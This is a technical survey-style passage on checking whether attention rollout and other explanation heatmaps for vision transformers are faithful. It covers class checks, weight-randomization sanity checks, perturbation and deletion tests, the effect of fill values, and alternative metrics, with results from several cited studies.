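A heatmap can look convincing and still have little to do with the prediction. Two checks that take little compute reveal the worst cases. The class check compares the maps for two different classes in the same image. The randomization check replaces trained weights with random ones to test whether the map changes.

### Explaining two classes in one image

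To check whether a map depends on the class, one can make two maps from a photograph of a dog and a cat, one for "dog" and one for "cat". Only the class differs between the two calculations, so any difference between the maps comes from the class score. Rollout, attention flow and raw attention don't use the class score, so they always fail this check, and only other methods need to be measured.

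Rank correlation is an obvious way to compare the two maps, but it makes sense to leave out the background, which can make very different maps look nearly identical. For example, if the dog and the cat each cover 20 of 196 patches, the "dog" map might rank the dog's patches first and the cat's next, while the "cat" map does the opposite and the background patches keep their order. These maps separate the two objects perfectly, yet their rank correlation is .99 because 156 patches have the same rank in both. Over the 40 object patches alone, it is −.50.

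A low correlation is not enough either, since two maps of pure noise would also have one. The share of the map's weight on each object shows whether the difference goes the right way. For class $c$ and an object that covers the patches $O$, it is

$$m_c(O) = \frac{\sum_{j \in O} s_j^{(c)}}{\sum_j s_j^{(c)}},$$

where $s_j^{(c)}$ is the score of patch $j$. (For maps with negative scores, use only the positive ones.) The numbers below are invented to show how to read the result.

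| | Rollout: on dog | Rollout: on cat | Class-specific map: on dog | Class-specific map: on cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining "dog" | .40 | .20 | .50 | .10 |
| Explaining "cat" | .40 | .20 | .20 | .40 |

The important comparison is down each column. The dog gets .40 in the rollout map whether the class is "dog" or "cat", perhaps just because it is bigger, so the "dog" map alone could misleadingly suggest that rollout had found the dog. In the class-specific map, the dog's share falls from .50 to .20 when the class changes from "dog" to "cat".

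The two objects should be quite different, because two breeds of dog, for example, may share most of their evidence, and similar maps would then be correct. *What Helps—and What Hurts* uses an elephant and a zebra. Its signed method, BiCAM, gave the elephant positive scores and the zebra negative ones when explaining "tusker", and the reverse when explaining "zebra".

The same study measured how well maps from ViT-B/16 matched the outline of the queried object in two collections of photographs, VOC and COCO. It turned each map into a mask by keeping the areas that scored above the midpoint between the map's lowest and highest scores. "Overlap" is again the shared area as a fraction of the total, and "precision" is the fraction of the mask that lies on the object.

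| | VOC: overlap | VOC: precision | COCO: overlap | COCO: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | .069 | .260 | .133 | .328 |
| Chefer and colleagues' relevance method | .168 | .492 | .116 | .427 |
| AGCAM | .356 | .593 | .281 | .421 |
| BiCAM, positive scores | .370 | .610 | .297 | .554 |

On COCO, the relevance method had higher precision than rollout but lower overlap, even though rollout cannot take into account which object the question is about. The relevance maps covered less of the object, which greatly lowers the overlap score. The share of weight suits this check better because, unlike overlap, it doesn't require a cutoff.

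Averaging a method's maps over all classes is another way to estimate how much the class contributes. In the breast MRI experiments of *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, averaging worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from .336 to .475, close to the score for a random order. Nearly everything useful in those maps seems to have come from the class, although the averaged version also used absolute gradients, which may explain part of the loss.

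### Whether relevance propagation is class-specific

Chefer and colleagues described the LRP variants they tried in 2021 as "practically class-agnostic". On ViT-Base, they masked the highest-ranked patches first and compared maps for the predicted class with maps for the correct class. For full LRP, the area under the accuracy curve was 41.94 with the predicted class and 41.93 with the correct class. For a version that stops at the last attention layer, it was 19.64 with both. For their own method, it improved from 17.03 with the predicted class to 16.04 with the correct class (lower is better).

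The predicted class is the correct one for most images, so most maps in this comparison would have been the same anyway. But their own method's score changed by a full point on the same images, so the test had some power to detect a difference. Similarly, in their pictures with two objects, only their method and Grad-CAM gave visibly different maps for the two classes, and they found Grad-CAM's unconvincing.

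One likely cause is the rule that shares relevance only among positive contributions, so that each unit passes on nonnegative shares that sum to 1. If every step works this way, the whole backward pass is one matrix $P$ whose rows are also nonnegative and sum to 1, and row $c$ is the map for class $c$. Rollout produces the same kind of matrix, so the rows of $P$ can become alike for the same reason. Moving at most a fraction $\kappa(P)$ of the weight turns the map for any class into the map for any other, where $\kappa$ is the Dobrushin coefficient. Real implementations have extra rules for products and residual connections, so this explains the tendency but not the exact figures.

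No later study seems to have repeated the comparison for these LRP variants on a vision transformer, so the claim lacks independent confirmation. It also may not hold for newer rules, which would need their own test. AttnLRP, for example, keeps negative relevance, and the argument about $P$ doesn't cover that case. For images, however, AttnLRP uses the γ-rule, which turns into the positive-only rule when γ is very large, so anyone who tunes γ would benefit from running the class check at the chosen value.

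### Replacing trained weights with random ones

Switching from "dog" to "cat" swaps one row of the classifier's weights for another. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, went further and replaced trained weights with random numbers. Their main test works like this:

1. Make a map for one class with the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the layer closest to the output with random numbers, and make the map for the same class again.
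3. Move down one layer at a time, leaving the layers above random, until the whole network is random.
4. Compare every new map with the original.

They also randomized one layer at a time, keeping the rest, and trained models on shuffled labels. A model trained on shuffled labels can only memorize its training images, so its maps should differ from those of a model trained on the correct labels.

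The experiments predate vision transformers. In Inception v3, a convolutional image classifier, plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds sharp transitions in an image without using a model. People had taken these maps for explanations because they expected a classifier to rely on an object's edges.

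The integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks had been randomized. The rank correlation stayed high for absolute scores, but with the signs included it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

### What rollout cannot detect

For rollout, part of the result follows without an experiment. The map depends only on the attention matrices, and each layer computes its attention matrix from the incoming states and its own query and key weights. A layer's value matrices, output projection and MLP act later, so they can affect attention only in the layers above. Those in the last layer therefore have no effect on the map.

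Randomizing the classifier, the final normalization, and the last block's value matrices, output projection and MLP leaves every attention matrix unchanged. In ViT-Base, these parts hold about 6.7 million of the 86 million weights. The model would then classify no better than chance, but its rollout, attention flow and raw attention maps would not change.

Randomizing the last block's queries and keys does change the map, but possibly not by much. Suppose the top $k$ of $L$ blocks become random. The old and new maps are then both weighted averages of the rows of $R^{(L-k)}$, the product of the untouched lower layers. The share of weight that can move is at most

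$$\kappa\left(R^{(L-k)}\right).$$

If the lower layers of a 12-layer model attend evenly, this limit is $\alpha^{12-k}$ for a residual weight of $\alpha$.

| Blocks randomized from the top | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.8$ | $\alpha = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .0005 | .09 | .31 |
| 6 | .016 | .26 | .53 |
| 9 | .125 | .51 | .73 |

With standard rollout, destroying the upper half of such a model would therefore move at most 1.6% of the map's weight. Real attention is less even, so the limit is usually higher. The ranking may also change more than the weight, because tiny shifts can reorder patches with nearly equal scores.

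Randomizing the lower blocks is more disruptive because it changes the input to every later layer. Rollout can therefore change under full randomization even if it is insensitive to the top of the network. In Biccari and colleagues' models, the trained and random profiles did differ.

Gradient-weighted maps change earlier. GAE multiplies each attention weight by a gradient that passes through the classifier, so randomizing the classifier alone changes its map. But the attention weights stay the same, and a patch that no head attends to still scores close to zero, so the new map inevitably resembles the original to some degree. GMAR uses the gradient only to weight whole heads, so its map can change even less.

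Relevance propagation also starts at the classifier, so randomizing the classifier generally changes its maps too. But with the positive-only rule, a random classifier changes only the starting shares, and the matrix for the layers below can blur them together again. The calculation that explains why these maps depend only weakly on the class therefore also predicts that they will do poorly on the randomization check.

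### Results on vision transformers

How much a map appears to change depends heavily on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) ran the check on a small vision transformer for medical images that produces its own explanation map. After full randomization, this map had a cosine similarity of .963 with the original, where 1 means the two are proportional. But the correlation between their patch rankings was negative, and their top 10% of patches overlapped by .109, close to the .10 expected by chance. A version of gradient-weighted rollout also had a cosine similarity close to 1, even though its ranking and top patches deteriorated.

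Cosine similarity is misleading here because the scores are all positive and close to their average. If two unrelated maps have the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, their cosine is about

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}.$$

If the scores in two maps vary by 20% around their average, the maps' cosine similarity is about .96 even when they are uncorrelated. Rollout maps are often this flat, so a high cosine similarity doesn't show that they failed the check. Subtracting the mean first, as Pearson correlation does, removes this problem.

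Measures of similarity between maps can still disagree. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces a transformer designed to give each patch its own contribution. When its layers were randomized, the Pearson correlation with the original maps stayed higher than the rank correlation. This can happen when a few high-scoring patches keep their scores while the order of the rest changes.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) randomized all linear layers of ViT-B/16. Maps from gradients, SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image) and GAE, presumably Chefer and colleagues' method, came closest to zero similarity to the trained model's maps. For LIME and KernelSHAP, which mask groups of neighbouring pixels, rank correlations were low, but similarity was about .86 on a measure that compares the direction of edges. Both methods take their pixel groups from the image,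 so the groups' borders stay the same however the model changes.

Other tests on transformers provide weaker evidence. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomized the attention modules of DeiT-small from the top down and found, by visual inspection only, that this destroyed its maps. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomized ten layers chosen at random in ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16. For rollout, the result would depend heavily on which layers were chosen, since a layer near the input affects far more of the map than one near the output. The study scored the change as one minus the absolute correlation, so a perfectly inverted map would count as unchanged.

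*Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (2023) tests maps from a detector that has a convolutional network below a transformer. When both parts had random weights, the maps were meaningless. When the convolutional network was trained and only the transformer was random, the maps were noisy but still highlighted parts of some relevant objects. The paper rightly takes this as evidence that the maps depend on the transformer, but the remaining highlights suggest that features from the convolutional network can shape a map even when the transformer is untrained.

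Nobody seems to have published results for plain rollout on a standard vision transformer. They would be easy to produce, and the first few follow from the derivation.

### Why a bigger change is not a better score

Researchers soon began to rank methods by how quickly their maps changed as the model's weights were randomized. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that this ranking disagreed with masking tests. They tested three convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet images, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several kinds of LRP beat the gradient methods on this masking test, although they did worse on the randomization check.

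Noise explains part of the conflict. A common similarity measure, SSIM, compares small regions of two maps $A$ and $B$, and contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances and $C$ is a small constant. For unrelated maps the covariance is zero, so the factor nearly vanishes. Random numbers would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradient maps are often noisy, and the test rewards them for it. Rank correlation has the same weakness.

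Randomizing layers from the top down also causes a problem. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, randomizing the layers above them cannot make the output depend on it. A faithful map should therefore leave the grass dark before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues saw this in VGG-16, another convolutional network, where the lake, the grass and other uniform areas stayed irrelevant after they randomized everything above layer 12.

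Strong features also tend to stay strong when weights are randomized. Suppose one group of inputs to a neuron is ten times as active as another group of the same size. If the strong group's random weights give it a positive total, Binder and colleagues' formula implies that the weaker group's total is larger in only about 3% of draws. They extend the argument to whole ReLU networks, so it applies only loosely to ViT-Base, whose MLPs use a different activation function.

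Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of the convolutional network ResNet-34 and found that the class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones, because most of the signal bypassed the random layer through the residual connection. The relevance maps barely changed, as they should when the scores are largely preserved. ViT-Base has 24 residual connections, so randomizing only the top of the network may leave much of the model's behaviour intact. Randomizing from the bottom up, or randomizing all layers at once, avoids much of this problem.

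Preprocessing can also determine whether a method passes. Taking absolute values hides changes of sign, which is why integrated gradients appeared to fail the 2018 test with absolute values but passed without them. Min-max scaling depends only on the highest and lowest scores in each map, so one extreme patch can compress the scores of all the others. Binder and colleagues instead divide each map by the root mean square of its scores.

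The result of a check also depends on the task and the random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) put two objects in each image, trained one model to recognize the first and another to recognize the second, and compared their maps with those of a random model. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed this version. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results depend on how the random weights are drawn. This would affect rollout, because very small query and key weights make attention almost even, while large ones make it sharp in arbitrary places.

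### Two revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two fixes in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Smooth MPRT (Model Parameter Randomisation Test) averages the maps from about 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained and random models. This removes much of the noise that improves a method's score under SSIM. The gradient methods then scored worse, and the largest gap between methods narrowed from about .38 to .34 on VGG-16 and from .50 to .46 on ResNet-18.

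Efficient MPRT needs only two maps, $e$ from the trained model and $\hat{e}$ from a fully random one. Its score is

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e})-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $\xi$ sorts a map's scores into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram. A random model should give a less informative map with a higher entropy, so a positive score is good. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, for example, the score is .25. The order of the layers no longer matters, and neither does the choice of similarity measure.

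But a histogram does not record positions. If randomization moved every highlight from the dog to the cat without changing the set of values, Efficient MPRT would give a score of zero, the same as for an unchanged map. For rollout maps, it makes sense to also report the rank correlation and the overlap of the top patches.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are by checking whether results stay stable under small disturbances and react to large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test averaged .61 over 16 combinations of model, data and explanation methods, compared with .62 for Smooth MPRT and .65 for Efficient MPRT. The gain is modest, and all the models were convolutional. Every method's explanations changed to some degree under randomization, and no method came out best on all tasks. Hedström and colleagues therefore think all the methods pass when the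 test is used for a yes-or-no answer, the only use that Binder and colleagues recommend.

### What failing and passing mean

Adebayo and colleagues point out that every explanation method ignores some changes to the model. Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A hospital might keep a trained vision transformer fixed and train two classifiers on top of it, one for tumours and one for fractures. Rollout would produce the same map of a given scan for both systems, even before either classifier was trained. It therefore cannot explain why a system chose a diagnosis or help anyone debug the part the hospital trained.

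The same insensitivity is not a fault if the map is meant to show where information could travel. The classifier doesn't move information between patches, so a correct map of that movement should stay the same when the classifier is randomized. Insensitivity to the last block's value matrices is harder to justify, because they determine what each head passes on.

If a map stays the same when all the network's weights are randomized, it can't show what the model learned, because it comes from the image, the architecture or the method itself. It may still help in studying effects of the architecture, such as the pull towards the first token under a causal mask.

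Passing these checks rules out very little. A program could pass both the class check's correlation test and the original randomization check by colouring the patches at random, using the model's weights and the class number only to seed the random number generator. Its maps would differ for every class and change completely whenever a single weight changed.

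## Measuring whether a map is faithful to the model

Researchers usually measure faithfulness with a perturbation test, which masks patches in the order the map ranks them. Rollout has ranked near the top or near the bottom of comparisons, depending on the choices made in setting up the test.

### The perturbation test step by step

For one image in ViT-Base, the test works like this:

1. Make the map once and rank the 196 patches by their scores.
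2. Mask the highest-ranked 10% and run the model on the masked image.
3. Record an output, such as the probability of the class that the model predicted for the intact image.
4. Mask the next 10% as well, and continue until the whole image is masked.
5. Plot the output against the share of patches masked and compute the area under the curve.
6. Repeat the test with the lowest-ranked patches first, and again with several random orders.
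7. Average the areas over many images.

Deletion, also known as positive perturbation, masks the highest-ranked patches first, and a small area under the curve indicates a more faithful map. Negative perturbation masks the lowest-ranked patches first, so a large area is better.

The curve below is invented to show the calculation. It uses steps of 25% to keep it short.

| Share masked | 0 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
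|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first | .9 | .5 | .2 | .1 | .1 | .325 |
| Random order | .9 | .7 | .5 | .3 | .1 | .500 |
| Lowest-ranked first | .9 | .9 | .8 | .5 | .1 | .675 |

The area comes from the trapezoid rule, which counts the first and last values half. For the top row it is

$$.25 \times \left(\tfrac{.9}{2} + .5 + .2 + .1 + \tfrac{.1}{2}\right) = .325.$$

A deletion area is hard to interpret on its own because it also depends on the model's confidence. If the model were half as confident at every step, the area would fall to about .16 although the ranking was no better. The map's .325 therefore has to be compared with the .500 for a random order, which uses no information from the map. Some studies instead report the gap between the two directions, here .675 − .325 = .35. A random order has the same expected curve in both directions, so the gap has a built-in baseline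 of zero.

Many studies also run an insertion test, which starts from an empty image and adds the highest-ranked patches first. If the empty image uses the same fill as negative perturbation, the two tests produce the same images in reverse order. For example, showing the top 30% of patches gives the same image as masking the bottom 70%. The two scores are then a single piece of evidence.

The output in step 3 can be a probability or the accuracy. Chefer and colleagues recorded accuracy on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. The prediction for a single image is either right or wrong at each step, so a smooth accuracy curve requires many images, while a probability can change gradually. The test can use either the predicted class or the correct class. To explain the model's decision, the predicted class is the appropriate choice, even when the prediction is wrong.

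*Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) applies their protocol to ViT-B/16 in steps of 5%, masking whole patches because the maps have no finer detail.

### How much combining layers helped on ImageNet

The table shows Chefer and colleagues' 2021 results for the predicted class in ViT-Base, as areas under the accuracy curve in percent. "Relevance" is their first method, which weights attention by relevance and gradients before multiplying across layers. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

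| | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last block | 23.99 | 45.55 | 21.56 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 33.05 |
| Relevance, last block only | 18.01 | 52.43 | 34.42 |
| Relevance, all blocks multiplied | 17.03 | 54.16 | 37.13 |
| Relevance, one block near the input | 27.33 | 37.42 | 10.09 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 7.46 |
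| Full LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 1.55 |

When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, the model kept almost as much accuracy with rollout's ranking as with the relevance method's. The tested version of full LRP was hardly better than removing pixels in random order.

The first four rows separate the effect of weighting attention from the effect of multiplying it across layers. Going from the last block to the full product widened the gap by 11.5 points for plain attention but only 2.7 for relevance-weighted attention, so most of the latter method's advantage comes from how it weights the last block. Chefer and colleagues drew the same conclusion.

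This doesn't quite fit the usual argument for rollout, that late positions hold mixtures and a map has to trace them back to the patches. If mixing were the main problem, the last block should do badly with any weighting. Perhaps positions in ViT-Base keep more of their own content than rollout assumes, as they do in BERT. Attention sinks may also hurt raw attention more, since gradients can remove the sinks that contribute nothing and rollout's product can spread their weight over the image. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations directly.

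### Images with two objects

Newer ImageNet results match the older ones on where rollout ranks. *What Helps—and What Hurts* sets the 196 patches to zero one at a time and reports the gap between the two directions. Its "LRP" row refers to the same relevance method.

| | ImageNet | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | .27 | .15 | .18 |
| Relevance method | .34 | .40 | .40 |
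| AGCAM | .37 | .43 | .41 |
| BiCAM | .38 | .46 | .44 |

Rollout's gap is about four fifths of the relevance method's on ImageNet, but less than two fifths on VOC images that contain two classes of object.

The likely reason is that rollout gives the same map whichever class is being tested. Most ImageNet photographs have one main subject, so the patches that feed the CLS token are largely the ones that support the predicted class. In a picture of a dog beside a car, rollout may rank the car's patches highest. Masking them first leaves the score for "dog" intact, so the deletion curve stays high. This fits the deletion areas on VOC, which were .71 for rollout and .52 for the relevance method.

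So a result on ImageNet overstates how well rollout works for uses that involve several objects. The other three methods also all use the class and rollout doesn't, so the comparison shows that rollout explains a class score poorly in such images, but not that it traces information badly.

The researchers also varied how many layers BiCAM sums. On VOC, the gap was .35 with only the last layer, .46 with the last four, .46 with the last eight and .47 with all twelve. Using several layers helped here too, but almost all the benefit came from the last four.

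### A study where rollout won, then lost

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* contains the strongest recent result in favour of rollout. The researchers trained a small vision transformer from scratch on semiconductor wafer maps, which are 64-by-64-pixel images of the working and faulty chips on a wafer. The model sorts them into eight defect patterns and a ninth class, "none". The researchers tested faithfulness by replacing pixels with zeros in 20 steps. The results come from one trained model and 198 wafers.

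| | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | .093 | .818 |
| Rollout | .221 | .689 |
| Random order | .480 | .480 |
| Grad-CAM | .492 | .488 |

Over three training runs, rollout averaged 0.211 and last-layer attention averaged 0.367. The result also holds on the 140 wafers that this model and three other networks all classified correctly, so the transformer's lower accuracy does not explain it.

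Rollout clearly finds pixels that this model relies on. The Grad-CAM score is less convincing. In a classifier that uses only the CLS token, the final patch states have zero gradient. Chefer and colleagues avoided this by using the last attention layer's CLS row as the feature map for Grad-CAM. The wafer study applied Grad-CAM to the last encoder layer, and one of its pictures shows a blank map. The researchers checked for nonzero gradients in the two convolutional networks but describe no such check for the transformer. A blank map ranks pixels arbitrarily, which would explain why Grad-CAM scored the same as a random order.

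If that is what happened, the comparison evaluates only one way of applying Grad-CAM. That would also explain why the result differs from *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, where Grad-CAM clearly beat a random order on a model built on a vision transformer. The researchers attribute about 42% of rollout's lead over convolutional Grad-CAM to rollout's direct use of the attention matrices, and that estimate depends on the same Grad-CAM result.

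The results were different on MVTec, a collection of photographs of products and materials such as carpet, leather and transistors. The models started from ImageNet weights and were trained to tell good items from defective ones. The researchers tested 200 defective items. Rollout's deletion area was .770, better than last-layer attention at .857 but worse than RISE at .656. Grad-CAM on the three other networks also did better than rollout, scoring between .413 and .671. On wafers it had scored between .43 and .53, which was much worse than rollout.

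The images, the task, the pretraining and the transformer's accuracy relative to the other networks all changed between the two datasets. The researchers suspect that the pretrained attention no longer matches what the fine-tuned classifier relies on. This is possible, but the test itself may have failed. If setting pixels to zero leaves flat grey areas in a photograph of a carpet, the classifier may well mistake them for damage. The probability of "defective" would then stay high whichever pixels were removed first, and even a perfect map would score badly.

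RISE's results are some evidence for this. On wafers its deletion areas were at most .13 for all four networks, but on MVTec they ranged from .656 to .938. An average of .938 means one network remained almost certain of a defect while most of the picture disappeared. RISE itself works by masking, so it would fail for the same reason. A random-order baseline on MVTec would help settle this. If random masking also leaves the probability high, the test can't be used to judge any of the maps.

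Areas are also hard to compare across networks, because networks differ in their confidence and in how masked pixels affect their output. Comparing rollout with last-layer attention on the same transformer is fairer, and the two methods ranked in the same order on both datasets.

### What the fill value does to the score

On wafers, zero is a sensible fill because it is the background value. Repeating the deletion test with a blurred copy of the wafer as the fill changed the order of the networks.

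| | Zeros | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with rollout | .221 | .693 |
| Swin with Grad-CAM | .440 | .700 |
| ResNet18 with Grad-CAM | .486 | .559 |
| DenseNet121 with Grad-CAM | .544 | .681 |

Rollout fell from first place to third, although neither the model nor the map had changed. The researchers point out that blurring a small cluster of faulty chips leaves a smudge in the same place, which may be enough for the model to recognize the pattern. In that case, picking out exactly the right cluster adds little to a map's score. Blurring therefore tests whether the model needs the fine detail there, which is a slightly different question.

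A fill can also fail by being too unlike the training images. The model never saw images with black squares during training, so its confidence may collapse because the input is unfamiliar rather than because evidence was removed. Confidence then collapses regardless of the order of removal, and all methods get similar scores.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the breast MRI study from September 2026, shows this happening. The model splits a scan into slices, computes features for each slice with a pretrained vision transformer, and combines them with a second transformer to classify the scan as no lesion, benign or malignant. The researchers masked patches of 116 test scans in steps of 5% and compared four methods. The first two filled the patches with black or white, using values far outside the range of the scans. The third filled them with the darkest value in each scan. The fourth,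 attention masking, leaves the image unchanged and stops the transformer from attending to the selected patches. The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better.

| | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | .355 | .409 | .476 | .512 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | .346 | .342 | .327 | .336 |
| Grad-CAM | .347 | .332 | .323 | .336 |
| GMAR (L1) | .355 | .369 | .376 | .412 |
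| HiResCAM | .358 | .383 | .388 | .417 |

The test is useless with black patches, where the best method beats a random order by only .009 and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by .176. Someone who used only black patches would wrongly conclude that none of these maps is faithful or, without the random baseline, might mistake .346 for a good score.

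The fill greatly changes how well the test can tell methods apart. The researchers conclude that the ranking of methods also depends strongly on the fill, but that seems too strong for these numbers. Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout hold the first two places in every column, and where they swap, the difference is at most .010, with confidence intervals of about ±.02.

The researchers prefer attention masking because it removes a patch completely and leaves the other intensities unchanged. It suits transformers, which can process a shorter list of tokens, but it isn't neutral either, because the model was trained on complete images. The study also mentions a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that retrains the model after removing the highest-ranked features. Retraining makes the masked images familiar to the model, but the test then measures a different model from the one that produced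 the map.

Rollout did no better than last-layer attention in the MRI study. With attention masking, the deletion areas were .413 and .407, and the insertion areas were .565 and .562. This is possibly because the researchers computed both maps within each slice and then weighted the slices by the second transformer's attention. Both maps therefore rank the slices the same way, so they have less room to differ. The classifier was right in only 57% of cases, so it's unclear how far the result applies to stronger models.

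### What one area can hide

The MRI researchers also computed the area over only the first 30% of masking. Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout tied at .336 over the full curve, but gradient-weighted rollout was slightly ahead over this first part, at .110 against Grad-CAM's .117. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence of a difference between the two methods. The partial area is still worth reporting, because people look at the brightest part of a heatmap and care little about the order of the dimmest patches.

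Some predictions stay the same no matter which patches are removed. For example, masking part of a wafer without defects does not create a defect. In the wafer study, rollout's deletion area was .593 for the class "none" and .094 for wafers with a defective ring at the edge. Leaving out "none" lowered the average from .211 to .163. The deletion test is therefore of little use for judging a map that explains why a scan looks healthy, and an average over classes depends on how many such cases it includes.

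Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) object to cumulative masking in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*. The test masks the lowest-ranked patches only after masking all the others, so it never measures their effect in an otherwise intact image. It also uses only the order of the scores, not the size of the differences between them.

SaCo, an alternative measure, ranks the pixels by score and splits them into equal groups, then replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value. For every pair of groups, it checks whether the one with the higher score also caused the larger fall in the model's confidence. If so, it adds the difference in their scores, and if not, it subtracts the difference. Dividing the result by the sum of all the differences gives a value between −1 and 1.

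Suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and masking them lowers the confidence by .30, .05 and .10. The first group beats both others, which gives +3 and +5. The second should have beaten the third but didn't, which gives −2. The result is

$$\frac{3 + 5 - 2}{3 + 5 + 2} = .6.$$

Wu and colleagues tested ten methods on three vision transformers. They report that the usual measures failed to separate some well-known methods from random scores, but SaCo succeeded. The rank correlation between SaCo and the usual measures was about .2, compared with .48 among the usual measures. They also found that using gradients and using several layers each made attention maps more faithful, which agrees with the first four rows of the ImageNet comparison.

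SaCo can penalize a correct map when features are redundant, because it masks one group at a time. If either of a cat's ears is enough for the model to recognize it, and the ears fall into different groups, masking one group changes nothing, so a map that rightly highlights both ears gets a lower score. With cumulative masking, the prediction would change once both ears were masked. SaCo also uses the size of the scores, but dividing by the total removes their overall scale. A nearly flat map therefore gets the same result before and after min-max scaling, so SaCo can't reveal that the contrast in the picture is artificial.

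### Testing the sign of the highest score

Rollout has no way to show that a patch counts against the predicted class, and neither has any other map with only positive scores. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, designed a simple test for this weakness. They take the input token $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, remove it, and measure the change in the probability of the predicted class $\hat{y}$:

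$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}.$$

If the score is positive, removing the token should lower the probability, so $\Delta C$ should be positive too. Opposite signs count as a violation. To depend less on any one kind of masking, the test averages over three: deleting the token, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a mask token or a zero vector.

They also separated the product of attention and gradient into its two factors to see which one helps. The table shows the share of inputs with a violation for customer reviews (Yelp), news articles (AG News) and questions about images (VQA 2.0).

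| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × absolute gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Raw attention does badly. It gets the sign wrong 40% of the time, which is not far from the roughly 50% expected if removing a token changed the probability only by random noise.

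Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the missing sign, but the third row shows that this explanation is incomplete. Absolute gradients can't indicate direction either, yet they cut the violations on AG News from 28% to 7%. For a map with only positive scores, the test measures only whether removing the top token lowers the probability. Absolute gradients seem to help by choosing a top token that matters more.

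On the question-answering model LXMERT, raw attention had violations in about 40% of cases but still scored well on two of the usual measures. Liu and colleagues suggest that those measures average over many tokens, so an error about the top token barely affects the score. Their own test covers only one token per input and counts even a tiny rise in probability as a full violation, so it works best alongside a masking curve.

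All nine methods they tested, including rollout, had some violations. On the transformers, methods that multiply attention by its gradient generally did best. The text experiments used older networks with a single attention mechanism on top, so the percentages for Yelp and AG News shouldn't be taken as estimates for a modern language model. You can do the same check on a rollout map of an image by masking the brightest patch and running the model once more to see whether the class probability falls.

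### Why object outlines are a poor substitute

Many papers also compare maps with outlines drawn by people. This comparison doesn't require masking, so it avoids giving the model strange inputs. However, it measures whether a map looks plausible to people rather than whether it is faithful to the model.

In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) distinguish "alignment", a map's agreement with the outlines, from "faithfulness", how much the highlighted regions influence the decision. They train a classifier with an extra term that rewards Grad-CAM scores inside the outline and penalizes those outside. On photographs of pets, the maps of a ViT-B/16 trained this way overlapped the outlines by 80.2%, compared with 3.2% for a model trained towards rougher target regions. Since training can make a map match an outline, a good match doesn't by itself establish that the model uses the object.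 Hundal and colleagues therefore tested faithfulness separately, and report a gain of more than 35% over recent work.

The cutoff used to turn a map into a mask can change which method scores higher. Chefer and colleagues kept every pixel above the map's mean score, and on ImageNet images with object outlines their relevance method beat rollout, with an overlap of 62.0% against 55.4%. *What Helps—and What Hurts* kept pixels above the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores, and rollout beat the same relevance method by .360 to .203. The two studies used different annotations, so the cutoff may not explain everything. But in the second study, 91% of the relevance method's mask lay on the object while covering only 22% of it, as happens when a few very high-scoring patches raise the midpoint. In that study's masking test, the relevance method was more faithful than rollout.

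In the BiCAM experiments, the two kinds of score are only loosely connected. BiCAM softens the attention weights with a temperature parameter, and a higher temperature spreads them more evenly. These are the results on VOC for three temperatures.

| Temperature | Overlap with outlines | Gap in the masking test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .105 | .447 |
| 2 | .370 | .463 |
| 3 | .206 | .490 |

The overlap more than triples from the first row to the second, while the masking result hardly changes. The researchers chose a temperature of 2, which gave the best overlap, although 3 gave a more faithful map.

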